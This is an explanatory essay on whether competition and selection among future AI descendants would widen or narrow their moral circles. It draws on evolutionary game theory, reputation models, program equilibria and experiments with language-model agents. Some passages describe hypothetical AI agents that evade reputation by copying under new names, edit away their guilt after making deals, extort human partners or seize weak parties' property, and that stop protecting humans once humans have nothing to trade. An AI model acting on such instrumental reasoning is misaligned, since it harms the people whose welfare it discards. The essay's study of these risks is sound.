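# Would competitive selection among AI descendants widen or narrow moral circles?

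## Moral circles, selection and AI descendants

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it counts for their own sake, together with the weight it gives to each of them. One person's circle may include family, friends and fellow citizens, give a little weight to strangers abroad and exclude fish, while another's may include every animal that can suffer. Philosophers and historians have mostly applied the idea to human beings, asking whether human concern has widened over the centuries.

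The same question arises about AI descendants, meaning future artificial minds derived from today's systems or institutions by copying, modification or design. If such minds copy, alter and compete with one another over long periods, some will leave more copies or gain more resources than others, and the population will come to resemble them. Biologists call this selection. It shaped whom animals look after, and it could do the same for AI descendants, which might end up caring about everything that can suffer or only about their own copies.

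### Four ways a circle can change

People talk about a circle "widening" as if it had a single radius, but at least four separate changes go by that name.

The most familiar change is in the kinds of being a circle includes, as when people who cared only about humans begin to care about pigs. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) defines expansion along these lines: a community's circle has expanded since some earlier time if and only if a number of entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. The paper leaves open which attribute qualifies a being for inclusion (sentience, reason, simply being alive). It also leaves open whether the change is an improvement, so two people can agree that a circle has expanded while one of them thinks the expansion is a mistake.

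Widening a moral circle too far can do damage. Anthis and Paez imagine a community that starts sharing its limited resources with a much larger group, some of whom have no claim to them, and leaves its original members much worse off. AI descendants could do the same on a larger scale. If they gave a trillion mindless programs the same weight as a trillion people, their circle would be very wide, but they would probably treat people badly. The programs would not be moral patients, that is, beings that others can wrong or harm whether or not they can return a favour.

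A moral circle can also gain members without anyone's sympathies changing. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, points out that humans are creating new beings who have, or at least might have, moral standing. This kind of growth is easy for software. An AI system that cares only about its own copies adds a member to its circle every time it copies itself. After enough copying, its circle has more members than the human species, but its sympathies are as narrow as when it started.

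Moral circles also vary in how much weight they give each member. Anthis and Paez describe the circle as a gradient that runs from wishing a being harm to caring about it more than about oneself. Psychologists who measure how people rank other beings find that family and friends come first, followed by the in-group, outsiders, most animals, and finally plants and villains. A population could keep the same beings in its circle for a thousand years while the weight it gave outsiders fell from a half to a thousandth.

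A moral circle can drop some members while it takes in others. Anthis and Paez give the example of a society that stops caring about one group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each. The circle then includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals. Their definition counts this as an expansion because it measures gross expansion, though they note that it could be modified to measure net change. Net change can also be misleading. If AI descendants stopped caring about the 8 billion humans now alive and began to care about 80 billion artificial minds, the circle would grow by 72 billion even though every human had lost protection. Anyone who claims that selection widens the circle therefore has to say who gains a place in it and who loses one.

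The moral circle a person professes can differ greatly from the one their choices imply. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed near 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the survey asked about pain and not about moral weight, but it is still large. Anthis and Paez conclude from it that in some societies the circle people report is widening while the circle their choices reveal has clearly narrowed. Competition acts on what agents do, so for AI descendants the circle their choices reveal matters more than the one they profess.

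### From Lecky and Darwin to Singer

The picture of circles around a person goes back at least to Hierocles, a second-century Stoic philosopher, who used it to rank a person's duties, with the strongest owed to those closest. He did not describe the circles growing. Anthis and Paez credit the modern form of that idea to the historian William Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolence first embraces only the family, then in turn a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Lecky thought that moral standards differed from age to age but changed in the same direction.

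Charles Darwin gave a similar sequence a biological beginning in *The Descent of Man*, published two years later. Luco (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, reconstructs Darwin's account in four stages. First, social animals acquire instincts that make them enjoy company and feel sympathy, though only for members of their own association. Second, memory allows regret, so a person who has followed hunger or fear against those instincts feels shame afterwards. Third, language lets the community state rules and disapprove of those who break them. Fourth, reason extends sympathy to more people. As tribes merge into nations, Darwin wrote, "the simplest reason would tell each individual" to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he has never met, after which only "an artificial barrier" keeps them from people of every nation. Sympathy then extends to all sentient beings.

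In Darwin's account of how sympathy spreads, natural selection acts mostly at the start, which matters for the case of AI. He thought that communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish and rear the most offspring. That is a reason for sympathy within a community but not beyond it. Kindness to animals, he wrote, "seems to arise incidentally" as human sympathies soften and spread, and the young then learn it by instruction and example. Darwin did not say that selection by itself produces universal concern.

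The philosopher Peter Singer made the image of an expanding moral circle famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He was replying to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who had claimed a few years earlier that natural selection should explain ethics at every level. Singer accepted that biology explained where altruism came from but denied that it settled how far altruism should extend. In his account, concern has spread from family and tribe to nation and race, and is beginning to reach all human beings. He thought the circle could justifiably stop expanding only when it included every being whose welfare our actions can affect.

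Singer asks for equal consideration of similar interests, which does not require equal treatment. A mouse and a human both have an interest in avoiding pain, and the mouse's pain matters no less because it is a mouse's. But humans also have interests in ideas and in their own plans that mice cannot have, so human and mouse lives need not have equal value. Singer draws the circle's outer boundary at sentience, the capacity to feel. The theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer had wanted to include all living things, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold had wanted to include the land itself. Singer answered that when he tries to imagine being a tree or a mountain, his imagination is blank, so including such things in the circle changes nothing.

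Moral circles have not widened steadily. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now care less than they once did about the wishes of dead ancestors, supernatural beings and the natural environment, and that some Roman philosophers discussed natural rights for all animals while later ones excluded animals. They think a serious reversal for groups such as women or children is unlikely. They worry more that the circle will keep growing but stop before it includes all sentient beings, perhaps leaving out artificial ones.

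### Cooperation and concern

An agent's moral circle is its scope of concern, the set of beings whose welfare it would protect even with nothing to gain. This differs from its scope of cooperation, the set of agents with whom it keeps agreements and exchanges benefits, though the two look alike from outside.

An agent's scope of cooperation can differ from its scope of concern. A meat company might sell on five continents, pay its suppliers on the day, honour contracts with buyers it will never meet, and refund spoiled shipments without argument, while keeping its pigs in crates too narrow to turn round in. Its scope of cooperation includes every trader on earth, but its scope of concern excludes the pigs. It may exclude the traders too, since the company might not spend a penny to help a supplier that went bankrupt and had nothing left to sell. The company's honesty is real and benefits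 the people who deal with it, but it is very weak evidence of whom the company cares about. Conversely, a recluse who would wade into a river to save a stranger's dog may trade with nobody.

Singer recounts an episode from French legal history in which principle and reciprocity led to different rules about foreigners' property. Under the old law, if a German who owned property in France died, the property was confiscated rather than passing to his heirs. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished that law in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Napoleonic Code limited the new right to foreigners whose own countries gave foreigners the same right in return, and the limit lasted until 1819. Singer tells this as a story of principle winning out over reciprocity. But while the limit was in force, foreigners whose governments did not reciprocate had no protection.

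As long as people own things, buy things and run the power stations, AI descendants that cooperate widely have reason to deal fairly with them, whether or not they care about people. If people one day have nothing left to trade, only the AI descendants' concern for them will protect them, just as only human concern protects farm animals now.

### How selection could act on AI systems

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection needs three conditions, none of which requires genes: members of a population differ (variation), each generation resembles the members it descends from (retention), and the differences affect how many descendants each member leaves (differential fitness). Customs, companies and software could all meet these conditions.

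Developers already create variation among AI systems by adapting one base model to many jobs, with different instructions and permissions. Rival developers also train on different data. An agent able to edit its own code could add more variation deliberately, whereas genes mutate at random.

Systems that spread by plain copying retain their traits most easily, because a copy of a file, unlike a child, is exact. A developer who trains a new model on an old one's outputs, or reuses its training recipe, passes on some traits and loses others, and may not know which. A self-modifying agent has a particular reason to preserve its goals, because a successor with other goals would not pursue the agent's current ones.

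Differences in fitness among AI systems come from whatever decides how many copies of each one run. For example, users renew one system and drop another, or a developer imitates a rival's successful design and retires its own. An agent that earned money could rent machines and run more copies of itself.

How much these pressures resemble nature depends on who, if anyone, is choosing. In directed selection, people or other planners choose which variants to keep, as dog breeders do, while in open competition variants spread by their own success. AI development today mixes the two, because a company chooses which model to release but must itself survive among competitors.

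If AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, something about them will probably evolve, but not necessarily their moral circles. Selection acts on moral concern only if systems differ in whom they care about, their copies inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many copies they leave. If two systems care about different beings but behave identically whenever their own spread is at stake, selection can't favor either kind of concern, and both can persist.

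Where concern for outsiders affects growth, even a small effect is enough for selection to change the makeup of a population. Suppose half of a population gives weight to outsiders and half gives none, and those who give none each leave 1% more copies per round of copying. After 463 rounds, they outnumber the others by a hundred to one. That would take more than 11,000 years for humans, with 25 years to a generation, but about fifteen months for software that copies itself once a day.

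That calculation assumes exact copying. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection on the average of a trait from the effect of changes made in copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for a system that gives weight to outsiders, 0 for one that does not), w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a system and its copies. The covariance term is selection, which lowers the average of z by about 0.0025 in the first round of the example. The other term is transmission, which is zero as long as every copy is exact. If developers retrain one in 200 of the indifferent copies each round to give weight to outsiders, transmission adds about 0.0025, which offsets selection, and the population stays evenly split. The numbers are invented, but in general people can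 maintain a trait that has a modest disadvantage for as long as they keep intervening. When they stop, selection makes the trait less common again.

### Two kinds of altruism

Arguments about how selection affects altruism tend to switch between two meanings of the word. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Motivational altruism is caring about another's welfare for its own sake, whatever the effect on reproduction. Singer opens his book with animals that seem to show the evolutionary kind, such as blackbirds whose warning calls alert the flock to a hawk and presumably help the hawk find the caller. The call can count as evolutionary altruism even if the blackbird doesn't care about the flock, and Singer warns that this is not altruism in the usual sense.

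In humans, altruistic motives and evolutionarily altruistic behaviour can occur separately. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child usually cares about the child for the child's own sake, so the motive is altruistic. The behaviour is selfish in evolutionary terms, since the child carries the parent's genes. A babysitter who works long hours for an unrelated family purely for the money has a self-interested motive. If she has fewer children of her own as a result, her behaviour is still evolutionarily altruistic, because it helps someone else's child reach adulthood while reducing her own reproduction.

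For an AI system, reproductive success means the number of copies it leaves or the resources it commands. A system might care sincerely about the people it works for, and they might keep and copy it for that reason. Its care would then be altruistic in motive but selfish in evolutionary terms, like a parent's care for a child, and selection would spread it. Another system might lose out to its rivals because a badly specified goal made it give computing time to strangers it did not care about. Selection would remove that system without narrowing anyone's moral circle.

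Even if selection removes evolutionary altruism, that does not imply that it removes care, unless caring also reduces the number of copies an AI leaves on balance. Whether caring does so depends on who does the copying and what they can detect.

### What the question assumes

The question of which way selection pushes the moral circle assumes that many agents compete with one another. If a single agent or alliance controlled everything, it would have no rivals, and its moral circle would depend on its own values. The question also assumes that values are not permanently locked in. After a permanent lock-in, one set of values would control the future and no later competition or argument could dislodge it, so the moral circle would depend on whose values were in force at the time. Anthis and Paez give the example of the moment when an artificial intelligence becomes the primary decision-maker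 in human society, and they suggest that faster moral change now could matter because it would affect which values are in place at that moment.

Where both assumptions hold, predictions conflict. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems that spread at others' expense, which would narrow the circle. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has argued that we can expect an altruistic future because agents who care about others can compete now and act on their values later. Singer expected rational, social beings anywhere, even "in some remote galaxy", to tend towards impartiality, though he allowed that the constraints on this tendency could be much stronger than they have been for us.

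## Repeated dealings and reputation: how selection can favour cooperation with strangers

Selection works against agents that help strangers unless the benefit somehow returns to them. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows why with two types of agent. A cooperator gives up c units of fitness so that another agent gains b units. A defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit. The same arithmetic holds for software and genes.

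Suppose 100 agents all deal with one another equally often, half of them cooperate, and helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 3. The cooperators then average about 0.5 each and the defectors about 1.5, so the defectors leave more copies until no cooperators remain. Everyone then averages 0, when they would have averaged 2 if all had cooperated. Selection has made everyone worse off, and no single agent could have prevented it by cooperating.

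Nowak describes five mechanisms by which selection can favour cooperation. Kin selection favours helping relatives, clustering favours helping neighbours, and competition between groups favours helping fellow members. The other two, direct and indirect reciprocity, can favour helping strangers, so they matter most for how widely AI descendants would cooperate.

### Meeting again

Direct reciprocity is an exchange of help between two agents who meet repeatedly. Let w be the chance that, after any round, the same two agents meet for another, which gives them 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose the cooperators play tit-for-tat, a strategy that helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last. Two such players each net b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and then nothing. Cooperating therefore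 pays better when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must exceed one third.

That condition only guarantees that a population of cooperators can resist a few defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses, because it cooperates in the first round with each partner and gets nothing back. Nowak also gives stricter conditions. With the same costs and benefits, w must exceed 1/2 for cooperators to do better than defectors in a population split evenly between them, and 3/5 for a single cooperator among defectors to have better odds of taking over than a variant with no effect on fitness (when selection is weak). When w is between 1/3 and 1/2, a population that starts out cooperative can stay that way, while one that starts half and half slides into defection. If AI descendants deal with each other under such conditions,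 how people build the early ones could decide the outcome for a long time.

### Which strategies win

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Tit-for-tat won this tournament and a second one. Axelrod concluded that players should not envy their opponent's score, should never defect first, should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and should not be too clever.

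*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, a 2015 critique of the tournaments, points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it only defects in reply. It still collected the most points overall because it scored well with other cooperative programs, while aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Its success therefore depended on which other programs had entered.

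Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they can go on retaliating against each other for a long time. Nowak describes a variant, generous tit-for-tat, that forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is two times in three when b = 3 and c = 1. In a long series, a partner who always defected against this strategy would receive 3 in two rounds out of three, or 2 a round on average, which is also what a steady cooperator nets. If the strategy forgave any more often, a partner would do better by always defecting. Selection can therefore favour some generosity, up to the point where others can exploit it.

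An even simpler strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. Nowak reports that it maintains cooperation better than tit-for-tat once cooperation is common, though tit-for-tat is better at getting cooperation started among defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift reliably cooperates only with partners who can make defection unprofitable. If it defects by accident against a partner who never retaliates, the defection brings a high payoff, so it keeps defecting until another accident interrupts it.

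Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested these ideas on a much larger scale, with 195 strategies and 45,600 tournaments. They varied the length of matches, the set of opponents and the chance that a move would be flipped (noise). No strategy did well everywhere, and earlier champions such as tit-for-tat were no longer among the best. Generosity helped in noisy tournaments, and quick retaliation helped in short matches. Contrary to Axelrod's advice, being a little envious helped and being clever did no harm. Several of the top strategies had been trained by computer.

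In the tournament, strategies did best when their rate of cooperation matched the population average. The tournament did not involve selection, since no strategies were copied, but the ranking shows which ones others would have reason to copy. If the ranking is a guide, selection favours newcomers that cooperate about as often as the existing population, whether that population is friendly or hostile.

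An extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough that the partner's best reply is to cooperate fully, and it takes most of the gains. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even though refusing lowered their own earnings. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), however, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew that they were playing a computer. Over half of the extortionate players ended with more than mutual cooperation would have given them. So the human taste for fairness may protect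 people less well in long dealings with what they know is a machine.

### Reputation

Most strangers meet only once, so the threat of a later round gives them no reason to cooperate. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps someone receives help from others who hear about it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

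Let q be the chance that an agent knows the reputation of whomever it meets, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except known defectors. In a population of cooperators, a cooperator nets b − c per exchange, the benefit of being helped minus the cost of helping. A defector gets help only from those who don't know its reputation, so it averages b(1 − q). Cooperators do better when q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents need to know the reputations of more than a third of the strangers they meet.

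People meet this condition by talking. Nowak notes that indirect reciprocity requires agents to follow a changing web of relationships and spread news about it, and that only humans seem to practise it in full. AI systems that read and write language could do so too, and could search a shared record of past dealings faster than a person can ask a friend.

Agents also need a rule for assigning reputations based on past actions. If helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one, cheats keep getting help because refusing them damages an agent's own reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated selection among such rules. The rule that emerged gives a good reputation to agents who help those with good reputations or refuse to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation to agents who do the opposite. One correct act is enough to restore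 a good reputation.

Under such a rule, helping an outcast damages the helper's reputation, so it matters a great deal how a being becomes an outcast. A judge that records only whether a being helped will treat a pauper who had nothing to give the same as a miser.

### Partners with little to return

Both of Nowak's conditions assume that agents are equally able to help. Suppose instead that a strong agent gives a weak one a benefit b at cost c in every round, and that the weak one can return only a fraction a of b. If either fails to help, the other withdraws for good. As long as the strong agent cooperates it nets ab − c per round, which adds up to (ab − c)/(1 − w). If it takes the weak agent's help and gives nothing, it gains ab once and nothing afterwards. It does at least as well by cooperating when

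w ≥ c/(ab).

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation with an equal partner (a = 1) requires at least a 1/3 chance of meeting again. The required chance rises to 2/3 for a partner half as able and 5/6 for one with two fifths of the ability. Below a = 1/3 it exceeds 1, so no chance of meeting again is high enough. The strong agent is then giving up 1 per round for help worth less than 1, so it would gain if the weak partner ended the relationship. The weak partner, who receives 3 per round, would want to continue.

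Permanent withdrawal is the weak partner's harshest possible response in this model, so forgiving strategies would need even better odds of meeting again. *Social dilemmas among unequals*, by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, proves a similar result for a game in which players put part of their income into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally. If permanent withdrawal cannot sustain full cooperation in this game, no other strategy can. The game also has a cut-off past which no chance of playing again is enough. When two players have equal incomes and their contributions grow by a factor of 1.6, full cooperation requires at least a 1/4 chance of playing again. If one player has four times the other's income, no chance is enough, because the richer player gains too little from the poorer one's contribution.

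Moderate inequality did less harm. In an online experiment with pairs of people, Hauser and colleagues also found that cooperation was strongest when the more productive partner had the higher income. Most of the richer players there gave the same share of their income as the poorer ones, even though this meant giving three times as much. People accepted a return in proportion to their partner's means. Whether AI descendants would do the same depends on whether they inherit that habit, because under the formula the stronger party has no reason to adopt it when the return is too small.

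Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) asked in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* how a planner should divide income among unequal players of the same kind of game. In one example with three players, whose contributions were multiplied by 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, simulated groups earned the most when the two more productive players received 65 and 35 per cent of the income and the least productive one received nothing. That player still got a third of what the others produced, but only because the game's rules divide the pot equally. Agents outside a laboratory are not obliged to share with someone who contributes nothing.

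The weak-partner formula is somewhat encouraging for people, because it only requires the weak partner's help to be worth more than the strong partner's costs. If keeping a person in comfort cost an AI system a thousandth of what that comfort is worth to the person, a would only have to exceed 0.001. A hairdresser can likewise trade with a surgeon who earns fifty times as much. But the cost includes whatever else the AI could have done with the same land and electricity, and under strong competition that could be a lot.

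The formula gives the strong agent nothing after the relationship ends, but in practice the strong agent might be able to take what the weak partner owns. If seizure brings it g in every later round, the condition becomes w ≥ c/(ab − g). A partner who is half as able and needed a 2/3 chance of another round loses all protection once g reaches 0.5, half the cost of one act of help. So a weak party needs to be hard to rob as well as useful, which is one reason property law and courts matter more to the poor than their everyday contact with courts would suggest.

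Reputation can also favour helping, because someone other than the recipient can return the help. If observers think well of agents that help the powerless, and reward them for it, the recipient's ability a drops out of the condition, and q > c/b is enough. People do this when they admire a donor to a children's hospital.

But a norm of that kind slows a population's growth. Suppose one recipient in ten can never return anything, b and c are as before, and every agent acts as donor once per round. If agents help everybody, each nets 1.7 per round. If they all agree to ignore the powerless, each nets 1.8. No member of the first population gains by neglecting the powerless, since it would lose its good reputation, but the second population grows faster when the two compete. Reputation can therefore keep the powerless within the scope of cooperation as long as populations with that norm don't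 have to compete hard against populations without it.

### What AI systems would do better and worse

The formulas depend on more than the size of b and c. Cooperation must benefit both sides, and agents must remember what others did, share that information, and catch and punish cheats. They must also have roughly equal power, as the weak partner's case shows. AI systems differ from people on each of these points, and some of the differences do not favour cooperation.

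AI descendants have the clearest advantage in memory and communication. People forget a slight from decades ago, or remember it wrongly, whereas a log stays accurate. Copies of one model could pass each other a full account of a negotiation, and might one day share internal representations directly, without putting them into words. This raises q, and may also raise the gains from cooperation, since many projects fail because the partners cannot explain to each other what they need.

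A reputation is useful only if its owner can't abandon it, and an agent that can copy itself under a new name can leave its bad record behind. This is harder for a human swindler, who keeps the same face after moving to another town. Other agents could respond by distrusting newcomers, which protects them from cheats but shuts out honest strangers, or by requiring each agent to have an owner who is liable for what it does.

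How long AI systems expect to deal with each other could also help or hinder cooperation. Software doesn't age, so two agents could in principle trade for centuries, with w close to 1. At present, however, developers retire models on published schedules. A known last round is worse for cooperation than a short game with an unknown end, because neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Neither side can then expect a reward for cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

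Whether agents have gains to share depends on what they want. People want food, company, rest, status and many other things in different amounts, so almost any two people can find a trade. Two agents that each wanted as much computing power as possible for a single project of its own would have far less to offer each other, although they could still gain by avoiding a fight or dividing up work. They could also merge into one agent that pursued both projects, but the weaker agent's goals would probably count for little.

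Roughly equal power may be the hardest condition to meet. Humans differ far less in strength or intelligence than one AI system could differ from another with a thousand times the hardware. Even so, an agent stronger than any one rival may be weaker than all of them together, and a threat to withdraw jointly can work where an individual's would not, as it does for trade unions. In the weak-partner formula, three partners who each return a fifth of b are not worth helping if the strong agent must spend 1 on each. If it can serve all three for a single cost of 1, and they would withdraw together, their joint return is three fifths of b and the required chance falls to 5/9.

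Finally, agents with enough computing power might calculate case by case when cheating would go unnoticed, whereas people rely on general rules such as honesty.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs, unlike people, can show a partner exactly how they decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games whose players submit programs that can read each other, and he named the stable outcomes program equilibria. The simplest example is a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, even though they have no reputations and won't play again. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

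Requiring the two programs' text to be identical is fragile, since one extra space would make the test fail. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a version that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that action. When it meets its own kind, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally, and every level above copies it. The program always helps a partner that always cooperates with it, and helps one that always defects 5 per cent of the time, so cooperating gains the partner 0.95b. With b = 3 that is 2.85, which exceeds the cost of 1.

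Readable code would greatly widen the scope of cooperation among AI descendants, provided that an agent can check that the code it reads is the code that will run. It would help weak agents much less. If the partner's help is worth only ab, cooperating with it gains 0.95ab, so with the same numbers a must exceed 0.35, barely above the one third required with repeated meetings. Tennenholtz also showed that programs can sustain any feasible division of the gains that leaves each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. A stable agreement could therefore leave a player with almost nothing if that is all it could secure against such an opponent.

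People would be at a further disadvantage in such a world, because nobody can read a human's decision procedure. An AI choosing between a program it can inspect and a person it has to trust would have a reason to prefer the program, even if the person is equally honest and useful. People could partly make up for this with contracts, deposits and AI representatives that sign on their behalf.

### Experiments with language models

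In December 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes published an early test of reciprocity among language models. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another gains more than the donor lost, and each agent could see how its peers had recently behaved. The game ran over generations, and successful agents influenced the strategies of later ones. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, Claude's societies earned still more, but the other two models did not use the option well.

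All three models played by the same rules, so the differences between them came from their training before any selection began. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The stability conditions explain why we should expect this variation, since the same b, c and q can support either a cooperative or an uncooperative population, and small early differences can decide which one develops. These models are nearly two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

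In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Eight agents, split into two arbitrary groups, spent ten rounds dividing points between their peers, and each kept a log of who had given what to whom. Each agent then made one-off decisions in which it could keep points for itself. Without a history, the agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points out of ten, depending on the model. With a history, they kept at most 2.8 on every model except GPT-6 Astra and the small GPT-4.1 nano.

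That generosity goes beyond what direct reciprocity can explain. In a one-off decision w is zero, so an agent that cared only about its own points would keep all ten whatever had happened before. The agents instead continued a pattern of giving they had seen, which Chen calls a generosity norm. But points have no further use to a language model, so giving them away mattered less than it would in a market where unprofitable agents disappear. Chen's agents also did not reproduce, so the experiment measures the dispositions selection would act on but not which of them would survive.

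Individual reputation mattered most in the stronger models. Chen gave agents a choice between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group, so a record of generosity can outweigh a group label if the model can keep track of it. Chen's agents all had the same ten points to divide in each round, so those who gave little could have given more. If agents had unequal resources, a record of points given would make the poorest look the stingiest.

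## Whether agents selected to cooperate would also care

Repeated dealings and reputation reward good behaviour whatever the motive, so they don't by themselves favour agents that care. Concern spreads only if it helps agents in some way that calculated good behaviour doesn't.

Since the late 1980s, economists have built models in which motives evolve. Agents inherit preferences that guide their choices, and the payoffs from those choices determine which preferences become common. The economist Ingela Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that preferences, unlike fixed habits, guide an agent even in situations that are completely new to it. An AI descendant that had come to care about people while they were useful might therefore go on protecting them after they had nothing left to trade, whereas one that had only learned to keep its bargains with them would no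 longer have any bargain requiring it to do so.

### Concern as a sign of trustworthiness

The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a conscience can benefit the person who has it, and he developed the idea in a book, *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose a shop owner wants to open a branch in a distant town, where she can't watch the till. If she hires an honest manager, each of them gains 5. If the manager steals, he gains 10 and she loses 5. If she hires nobody, both get 0. If she can tell what a manager is like, she won't hire one who cares only about money, because he would steal, so he earns nothing. She will hire one who would feel too guilty to steal, and he earns 5.

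This works only if the owner can tell the two managers apart. Frank thought that emotions help because they are hard to fake. A blush may embarrass a liar, but where trust matters, people benefit from being known to blush. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises the wider claim that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

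Some cheats survive because checking costs money. Suppose an owner can pay 1 to be certain of finding an honest manager, which leaves her with 4. If a share h of managers are honest, hiring one without checking brings her 5h − 5(1 − h) on average, or 10h − 5, which is more than 4 when h exceeds 0.9. Above that share, owners stop checking, and theft spreads because thieves earn 10 while honest managers earn 5. When the share falls below 0.9, owners check again and thieves can't find work. The honest share therefore stays around 90 per cent, or around 99 per cent if checking costs only 0.1.

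AI descendants that could inspect each other's workings could easily check whether a partner was trustworthy, so selection would strongly favour trustworthy agents. It would favour caring agents much less, because an inspector can look for exactly what it needs. A shop owner can't inspect a manager's mind for an instruction never to steal from her, so she has to look for a broad trait such as kindness. A manager too kind to rob her would probably also be too kind to kick a dog. An agent with readable code could show its partner the instruction itself, which would reassure the partner as well as kindness would but wouldn't make the agent treat a dog any better.

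No contract covers everything, and a partner who wants things to go well for the other side will handle a surprise better than one who only follows the contract. Agents that expect surprises therefore have a reason to look for partners who care about them. But an agent could care sincerely about its business partners and nobody else.

Self-editing would weaken the signal further. If an AI system could switch off its guilt after making a deal, which a person can't do, inspecting it beforehand would prove little. Its partners would have to keep inspecting it or make it give up the power to edit itself.

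Economists have worked out what evolves when agents meet in random pairs and see each other's motives perfectly. In one game that Alger describes, an agent that puts in effort x, while its partner puts in y, earns (m + ky)x − x². Each agent's effort makes the other's more productive when k is positive, as in a team, and less productive when k is negative, as when both fish the same lake. Each agent also gives the other's payoff some weight α, and the only stable weight is k/(2 − k). With k = 1/2 that is one third, so agents evolve to care about their partners. With k = −1/2 it is minus one fifth, so they evolve spite and will accept a loss to make the other worse off.

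Spite raises a fisher's own earnings in that game because the other fisher can see it and cuts back. If m = 10 and k = −1/2, two self-interested fishers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A newcomer who gives the other's payoff a weight of minus one half raises its effort to about 4.5, and the self-interested fisher it faces drops to about 3.9. The newcomer earns 16.02 and the other fisher 14.98. Motives that others can see therefore lead to goodwill among agents that work together and ill will among agents that compete for the same resources. AI descendants would probably both cooperate and compete, since they could share projects while competing for chips and electricity.

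Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) reach a similarly mixed result in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. They argue that commitment can explain the evolution of honesty and sincerity, even among agents who meet only once, but also that of anger and vengefulness. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player known for angrily refusing anything under 40 per cent will get better offers than one who accepts any offer.

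According to *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, Frank's theory is a version of an idea the philosopher David Gauthier defended in 1986. Gauthier held that a rational agent would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and would stick to it even when cheating would benefit it more. Critics have attacked this idea heavily, partly because an agent free to reconsider at the last moment seems to have every reason to cheat. The criticism matters most for agents that choose their own dispositions. A disposition built in by selection or a developer can persist without being rational at the moment of acting, as long as it is hard to remove.

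### Choosing partners

Unlike the agents in the fishing game, those in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) can choose whom they deal with. Any two of them will leave their current partners if they would both prefer to pair up. In one of the paper's games, a pair does best when one partner takes a bad role worth 2 and the other takes a good role worth 8. Selfish agents both refuse the bad role and get 3 each. Agents who care equally about both payoffs can take turns and average 5. But they are just as content if their partner takes the good role every time, since the total is still 10, so a greedier partner can leave them with 2.

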